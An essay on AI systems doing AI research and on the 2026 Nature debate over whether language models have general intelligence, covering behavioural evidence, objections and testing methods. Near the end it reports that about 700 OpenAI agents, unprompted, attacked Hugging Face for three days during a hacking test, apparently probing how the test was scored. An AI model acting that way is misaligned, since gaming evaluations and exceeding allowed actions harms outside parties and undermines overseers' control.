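AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher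 a few days, while people still set the priorities.

The companies produced all of these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Help Net Security's report on OpenAI's announcement says people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents successfully completed. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September.

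Kirgis and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two then-unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. Two cases are weak evidence, and authors may be hard on rival answers to their own questions. Still, the result fits the pattern in OpenAI's figures, where agents can do much of the work but people still have to correct it.

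The same agents can help people understand models. Nanda reports that a coding agent given Gurnee and colleagues' paper reproduced the lens fairly well, though he recommends checking its work. An agent could just as easily take a published finding about how models work and test it in a new design. That would shorten the time between understanding something and using it, which makes Hobbhahn and Chan's question more pressing than it was in 2023. Agents also make blind trial and error easier, so capability could keep growing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

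## The 2026 dispute in Nature over general intelligence in language models

In February 2026 four academics at UC San Diego claimed that language models already had general intelligence, and that nobody needed to look inside the models to see it. They made the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a Comment that *Nature* had invited. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the general intelligence claim earlier, comparing the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very slow by later standards but already general-purpose.

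### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they compare models with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. The difference is in breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

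Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads.
2. We should hold machines to the same standard.
3. Language models now do things that would be ample evidence of general intelligence in a person.
4. Rival explanations, such as that models only repeat patterns in their training text, have had to retreat after each new success.
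5. So general intelligence is also the best explanation of what the models do.

For the third premise they distinguish three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for the university.

| Level | What it takes | Do current models reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
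| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but hardly any people do either |

The San Diego trials of the imitation game are evidence for the first level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published the same month, supports part of the second. Leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate exams in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on graduate-level science questions. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Creative and practical reasoning are harder to mark than exam answers.

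Chen and colleagues also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of every kind of task, which no individual has. They add that it doesn't require superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond any person's, or a mind that works like a human one.

### Four of the objections they answer

The best-known objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues answer that models do solve new problems. Sceptics can reply that these problems resembled old ones and that models only interpolate between examples they have seen. A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points out that this claim is hard to test, because text varies in so many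 ways that almost any new question falls outside the range of the training examples in some respect.

The complaint about retreating explanations is fair against anyone who always predicts failure just beyond the latest success. But several failed explanations don't prove that the remaining one is true. In Berlin, the theories about von Osten's hat and about whispering failed too, even though Hans couldn't add. People who believe language models have general intelligence can explain away evidence just as easily if they treat each strange error as the sort of lapse people also have.

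Critics also say that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, and that language models show this ability by answering hypothetical questions. This reply defines a world model by behaviour. Block's lookup table could also answer hypothetical questions, so the reply works only for people who already accept a behavioural standard.

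They respond to the objection that models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, by pointing out that people also confidently assert false memories. A commenter on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* replies that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where her knowledge is thin and would probably make her errors there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. He offers no data, but his claim is testable, and it's a better objection than simply saying that models make mistakes.

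The last objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but most people would expect the faster learner to do better at an unfamiliar game, which is why Chollet built his measure of intelligence around learning.

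### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

*Nature* soon printed a short reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Their longer version is *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

They argue first that developers can game benchmarks. The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled judges with superficial tricks, and companies now train models on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations. Their best example is a medical study by Gu and colleagues (2025). Models kept answering accurately when key information was missing from the questions, yet their answers became unstable after small changes of other kinds. If a doctor could name a disease without the evidence for it, we would suspect that she had seen the answers. A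 high score on a medical exam therefore proves much less. The olympiad results are less affected because the problems are new each year, though of a familiar kind.

They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and other studies that found only a minority of firms were getting meaningful returns from it. This is weak evidence about intelligence, since a firm can also fail to profit from able employees. Chen and colleagues say that profitability is a possible result of general intelligence and not part of it.

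Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. The demand for robustness is reasonable, but Legg and Hutter's definition concerns only how well an agent performs, so it doesn't support the critics' third argument, which is about process.

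The argument is that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained task, which is right. They also claim that similar behaviour provides *no* insight into whether the process behind it supports judgement or reliable generalisation. This is too strong, because we know only from the pigeons' behaviour with new photographs that they had not simply memorised the old ones.

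### The same ratings for different reasons

Their main evidence about language models comes from a study of news sources that Quattrociocchi helped to run, reported in the preprint *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate outlets by fixed criteria.

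The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on the reliable ones, a third of which GPT-4o mini classified as unreliable. The researchers also had ratings from a second agency, Media Bias Fact Check, for 977 of the outlets. The models' classifications matched these ratings more than 90% of the time for outlets with high or low credibility. Their classifications differed for the middle group, of which GPT-4o mini classified 75% as unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half.

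The researchers asked the models for keywords explaining each rating. The models often gave "neutral tone" or "local news" for reliable outlets and "sensationalism" for unreliable ones. NewsGuard's raters also look at things a homepage may not show, such as how an outlet corrects its errors. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people in the published study often withheld judgement or lowered their confidence when the evidence was mixed, while models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was stated in the text.

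So a model can match an expert's verdicts while using other criteria, but the details are less clear than the critics suggest. In the preprint's main test, the models had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable", so they couldn't express doubt about the middle group. The keywords are also the models' own explanations, which are often a poor record of how a model reached its answer.

The ratings themselves give more convincing signs of a different process. All three models wrongly rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers found this by sorting the errors, without examining the models' internal workings. The study is therefore good evidence against trusting an overall rate of agreement, but it doesn't show that behaviour is uninformative.

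The legal philosopher Brian Leiter makes a similar point on his blog. He writes that law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from written judgments, and some of what influences judges is never written down.

### Is there a single thing to have?

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2026) objects more to the question than to the argument. He thinks human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so models have it in one sense and lack it in another. He also objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Their Comment explicitly sets superintelligence aside, but people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and the term brings to mind the robots of science fiction.

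A commenter at Daily Nous pointed out a related inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks people can do, but they call it anthropocentric to require a body, which critics say some of these tasks need.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, support Magnus's doubt. They reject the idea that machines advance along a single scale of intelligence, passing animals and then people. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in unfamiliar patterns. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, accepts this unevenness but still sides mostly with Chen and colleagues. He calls this general intelligence "jagged" and judges it by what systems do, not what they are.

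Magnus's doubt seems right, and it makes the headline question less important. But it doesn't end the dispute, because the same problem comes up for each individual ability. Someone who asks only whether a model can judge evidence still has to decide whether good verdicts are enough to show that it can.

### Salvaggio's objection

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, attacks what he calls functionalism, the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. When a model passes the bar exam, Salvaggio says, we should conclude only that it behaves as if it knew the law. Philosophers would usually call this assumption behaviourism. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, including their effects on other states inside the system, so they can deny that Block's table thinks.

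This is an objection to the view that behaviour constitutes intelligence. Chen and colleagues mainly treat behaviour as evidence, arguing that intelligence best explains it, but they define AGI in terms of tasks, which makes the two views easy to confuse.

Salvaggio's stronger argument is that engineers train these models to produce language that resembles the product of thought, so it is circular to judge the models by that resemblance. In the odds formula, such training raises the probability that a system without intelligence would sound intelligent, which makes sounding intelligent weaker evidence of intelligence.

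Salvaggio's objection is weak where success doesn't depend on resemblance. He grants that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of mathematical proofs that a program can check. His objection is strongest for consolation, advice and essays, where the reader's impression is often the only measure of success.

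### Should equal behaviour earn equal credit?

Chen and colleagues combine two claims when they ask for the same standard for machines as for people. One is about what general intelligence requires. If a person can have it while misremembering things and never making a great discovery, so can a machine. This claim is sound and answers critics who demand perfection.

The other claim, about evidence, is that behaviour which would convince us that a person is intelligent should also convince us that a machine is. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because the weight of any evidence depends on what else we know.

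The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this objection in the discussion at Daily Nous. He says that a quick look in a grocery shop is enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if he knew that many people were making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that a speaker is a human with a normal brain (and no phone to consult) is relevant to what her answers show, and taking this into account isn't a bias. Chen and colleagues write that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have from models, and Maudlin's point explains why that can be reasonable.

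Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could convince him that a machine was intelligent. He answered that performance alone could not, because the lookup table performs well and isn't intelligent. This goes too far, since the table shows only that good performance without intelligence is possible, not that it's likely. He added that language models prove a system that performs well without intelligence need not be larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

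An example with invented numbers shows how background knowledge and behaviour combine. Suppose someone starts at 1,000 to 1 against a machine's being intelligent, and an intelligent system is three times as likely as an unintelligent one to do well on each new kind of task. Ten independent successes multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which brings them to about 59 to 1 in favour. But if one shortcut works for all ten tasks, the last nine successes add nothing, and the odds are still about 333 to 1 against. Behaviour can therefore persuade a sceptic, but the tests have to be ones that no single trick could pass.

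In *AI and the human mind*, a further letter in *Nature* from April, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models altogether. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes when only the human mind is one. In his view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what a language model does as statistical optimisation of the next piece of text. He would accept that a machine is intelligent only on evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

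No physical system could meet that condition once people understood how the system worked. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person does in terms of nerve cells, we would still consider her intelligent and would conclude that they had found out how her intelligence works. Vannacci also treats the goal of training as if it were the mechanism. Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move, and it learned to do this partly by representing the state of the board, which nobody could have known from the goal alone. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer statement in Italian, he replies that complexity is not the same as mystery. That may be so, but Bergen is right that researchers still lack a detailed account of how these abilities arose.

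### Keeping to behaviour, but changing the situation

Maudlin's shopper can cut the fruit open, which corresponds to studying a model's internals, or he can taste it. Cherep and colleagues recommend something like tasting. They agree with the critics that different strategies can produce the same result, which they call equifinality. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount, one by finding out what the other side values and the other by making threats. But Cherep and colleagues think researchers can often tell the strategies apart by watching what an agent does along the way and how it reacts when its situation changes.

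They define the problem formally. Let M be the score on a test and φ a property we care about, such as an agent's strategy. If there are two agents A and B with

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a further measurement, taken from the agents' actions, that must differ whenever φ differs.

One of their examples is a pair of shopping assistants. Agent A recommends whatever has the highest rating, while agent B works out what the customer wants. As long as customers buy what either agent recommends, researchers can't tell the two apart from sales figures. If researchers change only the ratings, A's recommendations will change to match and B's should mostly stay the same. Cherep and colleagues have done such experiments by altering web pages before an agent sees them. The agents they tested reacted far more strongly than people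 to prices, ratings and nudges.

Their approach answers much of the reply in *Nature* while still relying on behavioural evidence. The medical study already fits this approach, since the researchers removed information and observed how this affected the answers. For the news ratings, one could rewrite a sober article in a sensational tone, keeping the facts the same, and see whether the rating changes.

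The formal definition specifies what a good test must do but not how to find one, and somebody must first decide which property matters. No test of this kind could expose Block's table. Cherep and colleagues accept that studying internals can add to what behaviour shows, and they don't want to replace ordinary benchmarks where the score identifies the property.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that intelligence consists in the activity of trying, failing and revising, not in the finished product. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if their activity also shares seven features, including repeated trial and revision, tolerance of uncertainty and responsiveness to the material. Sharing the same algorithm would be "hard" equivalence, which they consider too much to ask of a machine. By this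 standard, a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site goes through the same basic cycle as a mathematician.

Because researchers can observe these features in behaviour, Richardson and colleagues propose to rate people and machines on the same tasks. They also try to distinguish a real process from the appearance of one. For example, when several similar models debate a question, each round on average leaves their expected belief unchanged, so the debate adds little to a majority vote. The proposal is a useful list of things to test, but it seems too narrow as a definition, since a mathematician who sees a proof at once does less trying and revising than a colleague who struggles for a month, and nobody would call her less intelligent.

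### Which of the critics' claims have lasted

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also made factual claims about the systems of early 2026, some of which are now out of date. They wrote that language models struggle with long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction cut recent figures by up to a fifth. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The claim about long tasks is therefore out of date, at least for the kind of work METR tests. The critics were also concerned about reliability, and a model that succeeds half the time is still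 far from reliable.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down the models' proofs of a few of Paul Erdős's open problems, attributing them to fast recombination of known techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. That was a fair description at the time. Mathematicians quoted at Leiter Reports found that people had already solved several of the problems, and thought the right expert could easily have solved the others. But the description doesn't fit the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* lists among them results on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, which are among the most studied subjects in mathematics. Mathematicians will need some time to check the results that lack formal proofs and to decide how many of the ideas are new.

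GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games weaken the claim that models can't cope with novelty, though practice on similar games may explain part of those results.

The critics' claim that models lack persistent goals now needs qualifying. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated the attack for an August report, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Nobody had told them to do this, and they kept at it together for about three days. The attack also counts against Chen and colleagues' own statement that models don't form independent goals. Still, the agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and the attack doesn't show that they have goals that outlast a task.

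Other claims have held up better. Models still depend on people to correct them, as OpenAI's figures on its research agents show. The economic gap also remains. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier. The news study used models from 2024, so its figures may not apply to current ones. It would have to be repeated to find out whether newer models now withhold judgement when the evidence is mixed.
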